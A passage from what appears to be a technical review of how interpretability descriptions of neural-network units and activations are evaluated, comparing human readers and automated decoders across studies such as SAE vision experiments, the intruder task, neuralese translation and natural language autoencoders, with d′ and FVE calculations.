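In the same study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that have no distractors. They tested six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches and process them together. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on images with category labels (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, meant as a general basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

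The units were SAE directions from each model's last layer. To compare directions that have similar roles, the researchers took one image from each of 559 broad categories and, for each model, selected the three directions that contributed most to classifying it. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Some directions were selected for more than one image, so the number of distinct directions ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

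Readers saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heatmap of each photograph that marked where the direction was active. In the locating task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to be active. The researchers scored the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap that is cooler than the clicked spot, and m the share that is cooler than the heatmap's average. The score is

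s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on the hottest spot scores 1, and a click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5. If the activity is spread out, so that half of the image is below average, a click on a spot hotter than 90% of the image scores 0.90. If the activity is concentrated, so that 80% of the image is below average, the same click scores 0.75, because a reader who has found the right place should be able to click on a hotter spot.

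People clicking at random would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.5 for the spread-out example but 0.35 for the concentrated one, so 0.5 isn't always chance level. Colin and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that random clicks always average 0.5. In the later version, they say only that clicks on spots of above-average heat score above chance.

The covered squares showed that people guess the main object rather than guessing at random. Directions that help a model classify an image will often be active there. Testing a group that clicks without seeing any hints would measure how much of the score comes from guessing this way.

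In the naming task, readers saw the same hints and wrote a short description. The researchers collected about 900 descriptions per model, covering about 300 directions, and scored them for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they cropped each of the nine photographs around its hottest point and used CLIP to calculate how similar the description was to the crops. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated directions averaged 0.19. To measure agreement, they used a language model to calculate how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction were. Agreement can be high when everyone makes the same mistake, which is one reason to measure plausibility as well.

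Neither task has matching and mismatched options, so neither gives a d′. The last two columns of the table below come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a conference paper about the 228 people who did the locating task. "Broad similarity" is how often a model picks the same odd one out as people from three quite different things (chance is 33%).

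| Model | Locating (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Classification accuracy | Broad similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 80.0% | 40.8% |

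All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on locating, plausibility and agreement. The comparison with the smaller ViT-S is less clear because CLIP and DINOv3 scored within a point of it on locating. The earlier version of the paper described foundation models as less readable than both supervised models, but the later version mostly limits this claim to models of the same size.

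The locating result depends partly on how the researchers made the heatmaps. When they scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, with 73.8, but DINOv3 and CLIP were now less than two points behind. ViT-S fell to fourth, with 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained last, at 64.9 and 57.8, so their low scores are the most reliable part of the result.

The plausibility scores raise a similar concern because CLIP was both one of the models under test and the tool for scoring descriptions. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other models. ViT-B always ranked above the four foundation models, and SigLIP always ranked last. However, CLIP dropped from first to third among the foundation models when the researchers used BLIP for scoring.

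The directions also vary between training runs. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start, they found a close match for 80% of ViT-B's directions but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. Counting only matched directions changed the locating scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models.

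Each model had about 40 readers in the locating task, so most trials got only one click, as the researchers intended. In a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, they found that an estimate from 30 neurons with full data had a lower standard deviation (0.014) than one from all 80 neurons with three answers each (0.028). The design is good for comparing models, but it provides little information about how readable any particular direction is.

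### What made some models easier to read

The best predictor was how concentrated a model's directions were within an image. Colin and colleagues measured this with a formula that gives 0 if a heatmap is equally hot everywhere and 1 if all the heat is in a single pixel:

H = (√n − sum of the values / √(sum of their squares)) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels. The average H of a model's heatmaps had a correlation of 0.91 with its locating score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A small hot spot points to something definite, such as a wheel or an eye, while a large one leaves the reader to guess what the whole area has in common. DINOv3 fits this account. Its training encourages concentrated activity, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on locating.

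The correlation could come from the method itself, because the same kind of heatmap is used to measure concentration, to show readers where a direction is active and to score their clicks. The locating score doesn't simply reward concentration, since random clicks score lower on concentrated heatmaps. Agreement is a better check because it is calculated without a heatmap, but its correlation is the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.048.

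Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship in their 2023 data and found no reliable one. They compared individual units, mostly channels, rather than whole-model averages, and their readers chose between photographs instead of pointing to a place. Concentration may help only when people have to point or when heatmaps show them where to look. It may also distinguish between models without explaining why some units in the same model are easier than others.

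The other predictor of the locating score was broad similarity, with a correlation of 0.84. Fine-grained similarity, by contrast, concerns small visual differences between closely related images. All six models agreed with people on fine-grained similarity 83% to 88% of the time, and the correlation between this agreement and the locating score was not significant (−0.41). Colin and colleagues argue that models already match people's perception of fine detail, so further improvement in readability depends on whether models group things as people do, for instance by treating a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. On a second set of judgements about broad similarity, however, the correlation with the locating score was 0.71 (p = 0.11).

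With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and because several properties were tested against three scores, one or two correlations could reach that threshold by chance. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that concentration and broad similarity may also be correlated across these models, in which case the data can't separate their effects.

Having only six models also weakens the claim in the paper's title, that capability and interpretability are separate. Classification accuracy correlated with locating at −0.48. Accuracy at dividing images into regions correlated with locating at −0.54 and with plausibility at −0.77. None of these correlations is significant, but all are negative, and a comparison of six models could easily miss a true relationship of that size. The results give no sign that better models are easier to read, and they can't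 rule out that they are harder. Training one network several times, varying only the pressure towards concentrated activity, would be a more direct test than comparing more finished models.

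## Experiments that use words and learned messages

A brief search found no study that reported d′ for people matching written or symbolic descriptions of activations to inputs. The closest is a small check by Avrahamy and colleagues with three graduate students, which provides little evidence about how well people in general read such descriptions.

NLAs are an obvious system to test this way because their descriptions are in English. But in their main evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used language models as readers and used people only to check the models' judgments. Two of the researchers read 186 descriptions, judged whether each showed that the model suspected it was being tested, and agreed with an automated grader 97% of the time. They also graded 22 reports by automated auditors and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. Neither check involved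 matching a description to the text it came from. The 97% agreement rate also can't be converted to d′, because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

The rest of the evidence comes from related tasks, and in one of the closest, the "reader" was a statistical model of a person.

### Translating messages between machines

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, trained pairs of artificial agents to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of 64 numbers with no preassigned meaning. They called the resulting code "neuralese" and tried to translate it into English. This problem is similar to describing activations, and they note that any encoder and decoder can be seen as two players in a communication game.

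In two of the three games, both players saw the same pair of colours or bird photographs, and the speaker had to tell the listener which one was the target. In the third, each player had to drive a car to a goal without hitting the other player's car, which they couldn't see. The researchers also recorded nearly 400 driving games between pairs of people, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. These gave the researchers English phrases that served the same purpose as the agents' numerical messages.

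A simple way to translate a machine message is to pick the phrase that people use most often in the same situations. But people and agents may talk about different things in the same situation. An agent might report its exact position when most people would announce that they were about to turn. Andreas and colleagues instead looked for the phrase that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker could see. Let z be the machine message, z′ the English phrase, x_b the listener's own view and x_a a possible view of the speaker's. The mismatch between the two messages is

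mismatch = Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) × ln[p(x_a | z, x_b) / p(x_a | z′, x_b)]

where the sum runs over all the views the speaker might have. The researchers averaged this over the situations in which the messages were likely to occur, and chose the phrase with the lowest average.

Suppose a machine message makes it 90% likely that the target is the red square and 10% likely that it is the orange one. If "red" makes these probabilities 80% and 20%, the mismatch is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. If "bright" leaves them at 50% each, the mismatch is 0.368, so "red" is the better translation. Andreas and colleagues also proved that similar beliefs lead to similar results. If the average mismatch is at most D, a listener who always chooses the best action loses at most √(2D) of the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average mismatch of 0.037 limits the loss to 0.27.

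"Translating Neuralese" considers choosing translations by the listener's actions instead, but rejects this because it can produce false beliefs. In its example, the speaker sees a large hexagon and the listener only has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The listener's language has two words, one for shapes with few sides and one for shapes with many. The word for few sides happens to make the listener pull the right lever, so a translation based only on the listener's action would use that word, even though it is false of the hexagon.

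To test the translations, the researchers used what amounts to a two-option identification trial. The listener received a translated message and two possible views, and had to choose the one the speaker had seen. This listener was a regression model that scored how well the words of a phrase went with each view, ignoring their order. The researchers fitted it to people's data and found that it made the same choice as real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% of the time for birds and for driving. These are the results for the driving game, with d′ converted by the two-option formula:

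| Speaker | Listener | Translation | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | None | 85% | 1.47 |
| Person | Model of a person | None | 77% | 1.04 |
| Agent | Model of a person | By matching beliefs | 57% | 0.25 |
| Agent | Model of a person | By shared situations | 45% | −0.18 |
| Agent | Model of a person | Random phrase | 50% | 0 |
| Person | Agent | By matching beliefs | 61% | 0.40 |

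Translating by matching beliefs worked better than the alternatives but still lost most of the information. An agent could usually work out what its partner had seen from the original numbers, but the model of a person could rarely do so from the English translation. This is possibly because the translator could only choose among phrases people had already used, and some of what the agents communicated may have had no equivalent. Translation was much more successful for colours. The model listener did slightly better with translated machine messages than with people's own descriptions, which Andreas and colleagues take as a sign that the agents had found a more effective strategy than people.

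We can't treat the d′ of 0.25 as a measurement of people, because it comes from a model's answers. If the model disagrees with real people on 23% of driving trials, and even if that rate holds for translated messages, people could have scored anywhere from 34% to 80% on the same translations, compared with the model's 57%. The range is this wide because each trial has two options, so one side must be right whenever the model and a person disagree.

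### Finding the excerpt that doesn't belong

Other experiments test people without giving them a description to judge. Chang and colleagues introduced the word intrusion task in 2009 for topic models, which are programs that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A participant might see "goal, referee, oven, striker, penalty" and have to pick the word that doesn't belong. "Oven" stands out because the other words form a coherent group, but if the program had grouped unrelated words, the participant could only guess. Subramanian and colleagues later used the same task for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words.

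Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted this task to SAE units in language models. They object to the usual practice of having a language model write a one-sentence description of each unit and then testing the description. A low score may mean that the unit is incoherent or that the model was given too few examples or poor instructions. The practice also assumes that every understandable unit has a meaning that fits in a short sentence. They instead call a unit interpretable if a person can tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't, without having to explain how. An earlier version with the same title (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) required the person to tell the inputs apart by "intuitively" understanding the unit's meaning. The later definition requires only that people can tell the inputs apart, and this ability is all that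 d′ measures.

Each trial has five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the unit, and the tokens responsible are highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other units but not this one, and its highlighted tokens are chosen at random. For a unit that responds to measurement words, the activating excerpts might mention kilograms of steel and tons of wheat, while the intruder is about someone walking a dog. The four activating excerpts in a trial come from the same tenth of the unit's range, but the tenth varies between trials, so the test covers weak and strong responses rather than only the extremes used in most picture studies.

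The units came from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The authors were the only human readers, and they answered 10 to 20 trials for most units. They found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 units, where chance is 20%. In the 2025 version, the figure was 65% across 56 units. Both versions report 78% accuracy for the strongest responses, and in both a third of units scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%. These figures did not change when the number of units nearly doubled, so they may describe only the original 56.

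By the formula for five options, 64% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.46, and 78% to about 1.97. The formula assumes that readers already know the pattern they are looking for, but here they had to work it out from the same five excerpts that contained the intruder, which made the choice harder. A d′ of 1.46 therefore probably understates how well they could have told activating excerpts from others once they knew the pattern.

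The highlighting may instead have made the intruder easier to spot. Paulo and Belrose report that many units are active on several tokens in an excerpt, sometimes adjacent ones. Random highlighting is more likely to be scattered or to fall on words unrelated to the other highlighted words. A reader could sometimes pick the intruder because its highlighting looked haphazard, without working out what the unit responds to. The test would be fairer if the intruder's highlights marked tokens that activated some other unit.

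The readers also designed the test, so they knew how the intruders were chosen. They probably had more experience with SAE units than almost any other potential participant. Their results show that such units can be readable to experts, but not how readable they are to other people.

### How closely language models matched the readers

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to several language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.83 for the 105 units and 0.85 for the original 56. Among the other models, the ordinary correlation ranged from 0.80 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama found the intruder only 27% of the time, so a model that does poorly at the task is evidently a poor guide to which units people can understand.

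A correlation of 0.83 is high given how noisy the human scores are. With 15 trials, the score for a unit that readers get right 64% of the time has a standard error of about 12 points. The agreement between people is harder to interpret. Two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.87 across 40 units, but each unit had only three to five trials, and with four trials the standard error is about 24 points. If the readers saw different trials, random error should usually have made the correlation lower. They may have answered the same trials, in which case an unusually easy or hard set of excerpts would have raised or lowered both scores together. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one of these readers' scores but only 0.69 with the other's.

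On most units, the human readers scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose welcome this as a sign that language models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because people could remember earlier excerpts for the same unit, while Claude started afresh on every trial. The researchers shuffled the units to limit this advantage but couldn't remove it.

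They also wanted a cheaper test than asking a large language model. In example embedding scoring, a small model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers so that similar excerpts get similar lists. The researchers then take a new excerpt that activates the unit and calculate

Δ = average similarity to activating excerpts − average similarity to other excerpts

They do the reverse for a new excerpt that doesn't activate the unit, and summarise how well the differences separate the two kinds as an AUC. No person or language model has to answer anything. The table shows how closely this and other automated scores tracked the human intruder scores:

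| Automated score | Written description? | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, model trained for the task | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing: does the highlighted token activate the unit? | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder task, answered by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection: does anything in the excerpt activate the unit? | Yes | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, model not trained for the task | No | 0.42 |

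The embedding method depended heavily on training. Without training, the model probably couldn't interpret the highlighting. In the 2025 version, which used a different, smaller, untrained model, the correlation was only 0.48.

The fuzzing result is the most relevant to written descriptions. A language model that reads a description of a unit and judges highlighted tokens does well on roughly the same units as people do when they see only excerpts. Units with a clear pattern apparently also tend to get usable descriptions. But the people never read those descriptions, so the correlation can't show whether the descriptions would have helped or misled them.

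Paulo and Belrose also used a variant of the task to study whether a unit means the same thing at different activation strengths. All five excerpts activated the unit, but one did so more strongly or weakly than the rest. If a unit recorded only whether one pattern was present, the excerpts would look alike and the intruder would be impossible to identify. Llama 3.1 70B, which answered these trials instead of people, found a very weak intruder among very strong excerpts 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, it found the intruder about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong excerpt showed the pattern most clearly and so looked the most typical. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most units can't be simple on-off detectors with a single meaning. But this result depends on one language model's choices, and people might have chosen differently.

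### Writing phrases to fit a description

Readers can also show what they understood by writing examples. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a compact notation for describing units, loosely based on the patterns programmers use to search text. One element stands for an exact string, another for all forms of a word and a third for a whole category. A unit that responds to times in the afternoon is described as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, meaning any time followed by "p.m.".

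They recruited 24 AI experts from their own institution and chose 12 units from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each participant read a description, either in the notation or in ordinary English, and wrote three phrases that should activate the unit and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran all four through the model and calculated

score = strongest activation on the three phrases − activation on the near miss

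People scored at least as well with the notation as with English on 9 of the 12 units. This is weak evidence that the notation is better, because if the two were equally good, the notation would still score higher on nine or more units about 7% of the time, and the nine includes any ties. The notation's advantage may also come partly from its shorter descriptions. The method used for the English descriptions writes long ones, with a median of 139 characters across a larger sample, against 41 for the notation. The researchers tested another method, with a median of 55, elsewhere in the paper but left it out of the user study.

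The individual answers are more informative than the count because they show how the English descriptions could mislead participants. One unit responded to variants of "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase often signals anticipation or prediction. One participant relied on this detail and wrote a phrase, intended as a near miss, about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means. The phrase activated the unit strongly because the unit responded to the words, not the idea of prediction. For the unit that responded to "p.m.", everyone who saw the notation included "p.m." in their phrases, while one reader of the English version described an evening hour without it.

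English did much better than the notation on two units. One of these units responded to days of the week, but mainly within full sentences. Many people who saw the notation understood the category but not the need for a sentence, so they wrote only a word such as "Monday", which hardly activated the unit.

A score like this can't be converted to d′ because it measures how strongly the unit responded, not how often people were right. Counting phrases that activated the unit as hits and near misses that activated it as false alarms wouldn't solve the problem, because participants chose their own near misses. A cautious participant could avoid false alarms by writing something unrelated, while a more ambitious one might test the boundary and sometimes cross it. Taking the strongest of three phrases also rewards luck. If each phrase had an independent 50% chance of activating the unit, at least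 one would do so 87.5% of the time.

### Rating and marking

A further study used more people but a less demanding task. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe units in image networks with logical formulas. For example, "(cat AND white) OR dog" describes a unit that is active on white cats and on dogs of any colour. A program chooses the formula whose concepts best overlap with the places where the unit is active:

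overlap = area covered by both / area covered by either

If the unit is active on 100 pixels, the formula covers 150 and they share 50, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25.

To calculate this, the program has to know where each concept appears in each image. Earlier methods relied on people to outline the concepts, or on a model with a fixed vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin used a model that can look for any concept a user names. They then asked 100 participants to look at images with the active areas marked and rate formulas from 1 to 5 in three ways: how many of the concepts appeared in those areas (alignment), how many had the right level of detail (precision) and how many mattered for the network's task (relevance). These are the average ratings for a network that identifies bird species:

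| How the program located concepts | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines by people, from a different image collection | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Model with a fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Model that accepts any concept | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The fixed vocabulary scored highest for alignment, probably because it contained the word "bird". Every image showed a bird, so the word was nearly always true, and La Rosa and Gilpin note that non-experts find it hard to give such a label a low score. But the word doesn't distinguish one unit from another, so a reader given only this word would perform at chance in an identification trial where every photograph showed a bird.

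Relevance is a better guide here, but the comparison favoured the new method. La Rosa and Gilpin had refined its concept list for the task, adding species, colours and parts of birds, while the other two methods had to use general vocabularies. On a network that recognises places, where human outlines were available, the new method scored only 0.21 points higher than those outlines on relevance, and the two tied on alignment at 3.53.

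None of these ratings can yield a d′, because participants had no mismatched formulas to reject. The crowdsourced judgements in *Beyond Top Activations* can, but it would measure only how well people spot concepts in images.

Asking people to mark images comes closer to testing whether they can predict a unit's activity. The image-marking study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* started with 21 participants and covered only two units, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. If researchers divided each image into regions, they could count marks on active regions as hits and marks on inactive ones as false alarms. But neighbouring regions usually show parts of the same object, so one correct guess can produce many hits. The resulting d′ would also describe only these two units, even if it were precise.

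### Which results convert to d′

The tasks differ in who answered and in what they had to know:

| Study | Who answered | What they did | Can it give a d′? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and colleagues | A model of a person | Chose between two views after reading a translated message | Yes, but for the model: 0.25 in the driving game |
| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | Found the odd excerpt among five | Roughly: about 1.46 |
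| Boggust and colleagues | 24 AI experts | Wrote phrases to fit a description | No |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | 100 participants | Rated formulas | No |
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | 21 participants at the start | Marked where a unit would be active | Only with hits and false alarms for separate regions |

The two values of d′ shouldn't be compared, because one is for an artificial listener that reads English and the other is for people who read no description.

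Small changes would make several of these studies more useful. La Rosa and Gilpin could mix in formulas that belong to other units and ask for the same ratings, which would give a full ROC curve. Boggust and colleagues could write the test phrases themselves and ask people which ones activate the unit, so that everyone judged the same near misses.

Researchers could extend the intruder task by comparing three groups of readers. The first group would see the usual five excerpts. The second would see a written description of the unit and two excerpts, only one of which activates it. The third would choose between the same two excerpts, but would see four activating excerpts instead of the description. If the third group did well and the second did badly, the unit would have a pattern that people can recognise, but the description would have failed to convey it.

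## Scoring the same descriptions with an automated decoder

When people fail an identification trial, the description may lack the information they need, or it may contain that information in a form they can't use. Researchers can investigate which is true by giving the same description to an automated decoder.

### Rebuilding the activation

The squared distance between a true activation and the vector that an NLA's reconstructor rebuilds from the description is hard to interpret by itself. An error of 0.16 is small if activations differ a lot from one another, and large if they are nearly identical. Researchers therefore compare the decoder's error with the error they would get by ignoring the description and always answering with the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

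FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the decoder / average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the decoder does no better than predicting the average, and a negative FVE means it does worse.

The six-number activations for "Whisk the eggs, then add the" and "The court adjourned until" have an average of (0.75, −1.2, 0.2, 1.1, −0.55, 0.95), and each has a squared distance of 2.62 from that average. The rebuilt vector for the eggs sentence had a squared error of 0.16 in the earlier example. If the squared error for the court sentence were 0.62, the average error would be 0.39 and the FVE would be 1 − 0.39/2.62 = 0.85.

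Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs they trained on three Claude models. For an NLA on Google's Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little FVE when applied to lightly retrained versions of the model it was trained on.

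Some papers instead report cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It has no fixed chance level, because activations of unrelated texts often point in similar directions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity between rebuilt vectors and the wrong activations, then dividing by the largest possible gain over that average. If the raw similarity is 0.8 and the average for wrong activations is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. An NLA for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 on this measure.

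Šekrst and Geld point out that FVE compares vectors rather than claims, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that a description conveys 70% of what the model was thinking. FVE also gives the most weight to whatever makes activations differ most, which may be the topic or the style of the text. The verbalizer already reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training, when it has only learned to imitate summaries that another model wrote from the text. The improvement from that level to 0.7 is therefore more informative than the full 0.7.

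FVE is also an unreliable guide to how useful the descriptions are. Of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' three NLAs, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. The three target models differ, so this comparison is rough. Bazzani and Mossing compared NLAs for a single model, Qwen3-8B, at different stages of training. All of their evaluation scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may help an auditor more than it helps the reconstructor, so training replaces it.

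### Picking out the right activation

Researchers can also give a decoder a task similar to the readers'. In pairwise identification, they check whether the rebuilt vector is closer to the true activation than to another one. The rebuilt vector for the eggs sentence has a squared distance of 0.16 from the true activation and 8.29 from the activation for the court sentence, so the decoder passes easily.

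A decoder can pass this test with a very poor reconstruction. If it always returned a vector only a tenth of the way from the average to the true activation, its FVE would be 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, but it would still identify both sentences correctly. A decoder can also fail with a good reconstruction if the wrong activation is very similar to the true one. Suppose a neighbouring word had the same activation as the eggs sentence, except that the fourth number was 2.1 instead of 2.4. The rebuilt vector would be closer to the neighbour (0.07) than to the true activation (0.16). The choice of distractors therefore matters as much for decoders as for people.

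Denamganaï tested one published NLA on 40 conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor rebuilt one vector from the true description and one from each of eight descriptions of other conversations. The vector from the true description was closest to the real activation every time, so all 320 comparisons were correct. A perfect score gives no finite d′, but it does suggest a rough lower limit of about 3.1. That d′ corresponds to 93% correct on nine-option trials, and a reconstructor with that accuracy would get 40 out of 40 about 5% of the time.

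Using many more options makes a perfect score less likely. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a system that Chalnev developed independently and that resembles an NLA. For each activation in a pool of 1,000, the system wrote a description, converted it back into a vector and looked for the nearest activation in the pool. The nearest one was the original 95.7% of the time, and the original was among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. By the formula for 1,000 options, 95.7% corresponds to a d′ of about 5.1. A two-option test would have been almost useless here, because the same d′ gives a score of 99.98%.

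These retrievals succeeded even though the raw cosine similarity was only about 0.8. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and an error spread over all of them rarely moves the rebuilt vector far towards any one wrong activation. The post presents the result mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

### Answering questions from a description

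A decoder can answer questions instead of reconstructing anything. Huang and colleagues built the Predictive Concept Decoder, which works from a list of concepts, and trained it in two stages. In the first, they split passages of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens each. The language model under study read the first two stretches, the encoder turned the model's activations for the second into concepts, and the decoder used those concepts to predict the third. No one had to label anything, because the actual third stretch was the right answer.

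In the second stage, the researchers trained the decoder to answer multiple-choice questions about what the model assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. The training questions covered 78 attributes, and the test questions covered two others, gender and age. The researchers compared the decoder with LatentQA, which receives the full activations. The concept decoder was much less accurate than LatentQA when it had little first-stage training, but about as accurate from 36 million tokens onwards. Reducing the activations to a few concepts therefore lost little of the information needed to answer these questions.

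The decoder worked well only with concepts from an encoder trained together with it. When the researchers substituted a separately trained SAE, the decoder's answers were poor. Part of its success may therefore depend on how the encoder and decoder adapted to each other, which makes it harder to know what a person could do with the list of concepts.

Bazzani and Mossing used a reader that had not trained with the encoder in this way. They asked Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essayist's native language, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight places in the text. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, so the descriptions had evidently made some information easier to use. People could answer the same questions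 from the same descriptions, but they would also need to try with only the text. Some people might do far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, as Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did.

Researchers can convert results like these to d′ if they keep the kinds of error separate. For Huang and colleagues' gender questions, an answer of "female" could count as a hit when the model assumed a woman and as a false alarm when it assumed a man. The formula for four options would be a poor choice because one option is "none of the above", which is not interchangeable with the others.

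### Why a decoder can succeed where people fail

NLA training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description therefore has to identify the activation but doesn't have to explain it. Similarly, a library's catalogue number lets a librarian find the right book but doesn't tell anyone else what the book is about.

A reconstructor also gets far more training than a person. It processes a huge number of descriptions and receives the correct activation as feedback after each one, so it can learn what the verbalizer tends to write in every situation. Denamganaï also points out that the reconstructor's answers are compared with the true activation, which people never see. This helps with claims that can't be checked against the text, such as which word the model predicted next.

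For these reasons, Denamganaï treats the reconstructor's score as an upper limit on what people could achieve. This is reasonable when the distractors concern other topics, but it may not hold when they differ only in details. Dingeto changed 1,517 claims in the descriptions from the Qwen-2.5-7B NLA, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes clearly made the reconstruction worse. The test was not very sensitive, so the true figure is probably higher. Even so, the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the general meaning of the text, so a person who noticed a wrong detail could do better on some trials.

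Dingeto also looked for the private conventions that Denamganaï warned about, using small models and invented texts for which the true content of every activation was known. Describers and reconstructors that were trained together came to rely partly on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor given the same descriptions made little use of this wording but still used the true claims. Researchers can check any description system in the same way by comparing its own decoder with an independent one. If the score is much lower with the independent decoder, people will probably struggle with the descriptions too.

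### How NLA training keeps the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the first stage of training, which uses summaries, the warm start. Without it, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 generates the summaries from snippets of text, describing what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, since Claude's summaries are guesses made without seeing the activations.

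The penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Andreas and colleagues used the same formula to compare two messages, but here it compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next word with those it had after the warm start. Suppose that after the warm start, the verbalizer would continue a description with "hospital" 60% of the time, "ward" 39.9% and "blue" 0.1%. If training changed this to 90% "hospital" and 10% "ward", the penalty would be 0.23. If training changed it to 90% "blue" and 10% "hospital", the penalty would be 5.94, so this change would have to improve the reconstruction far more to outweigh the penalty.

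The penalty helps preserve the style of the text but not its accuracy, because a false word that was already likely adds little to the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the quality of the writing still declined steadily during training. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding claims that another language model judged true and penalising those it judged false. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of qualifications, but doing it only for the last 50 steps made them more accurate without this problem.

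Another undesirable solution is to copy out the whole input. Keeping descriptions under 500 tokens prevents this, because the training texts are often longer. Some descriptions still quote whole sentences from the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor, to test whether it relied on more than the ordinary meaning of the words. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but these changes also removed information. Two other tests on smaller models gave consistent results. Denamganaï had an uninvolved language model reword the descriptions, which harmed reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing them with descriptions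 of other activations. Dingeto found that reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when the words that carry most of the meaning were removed.

These results make it unlikely that these decoders depended heavily on exact wording, punctuation or order. They can't rule out unusual uses of meaning, because a faithful paraphrase or translation preserves meaning.

### Giving people and decoders the same trials

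In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) compared people's ability to recognise objects with that of a decoder, a simple program that tried to recognise the same objects from the activity of monkeys' neurons. They wanted to know which brain activity could account for people's ability.

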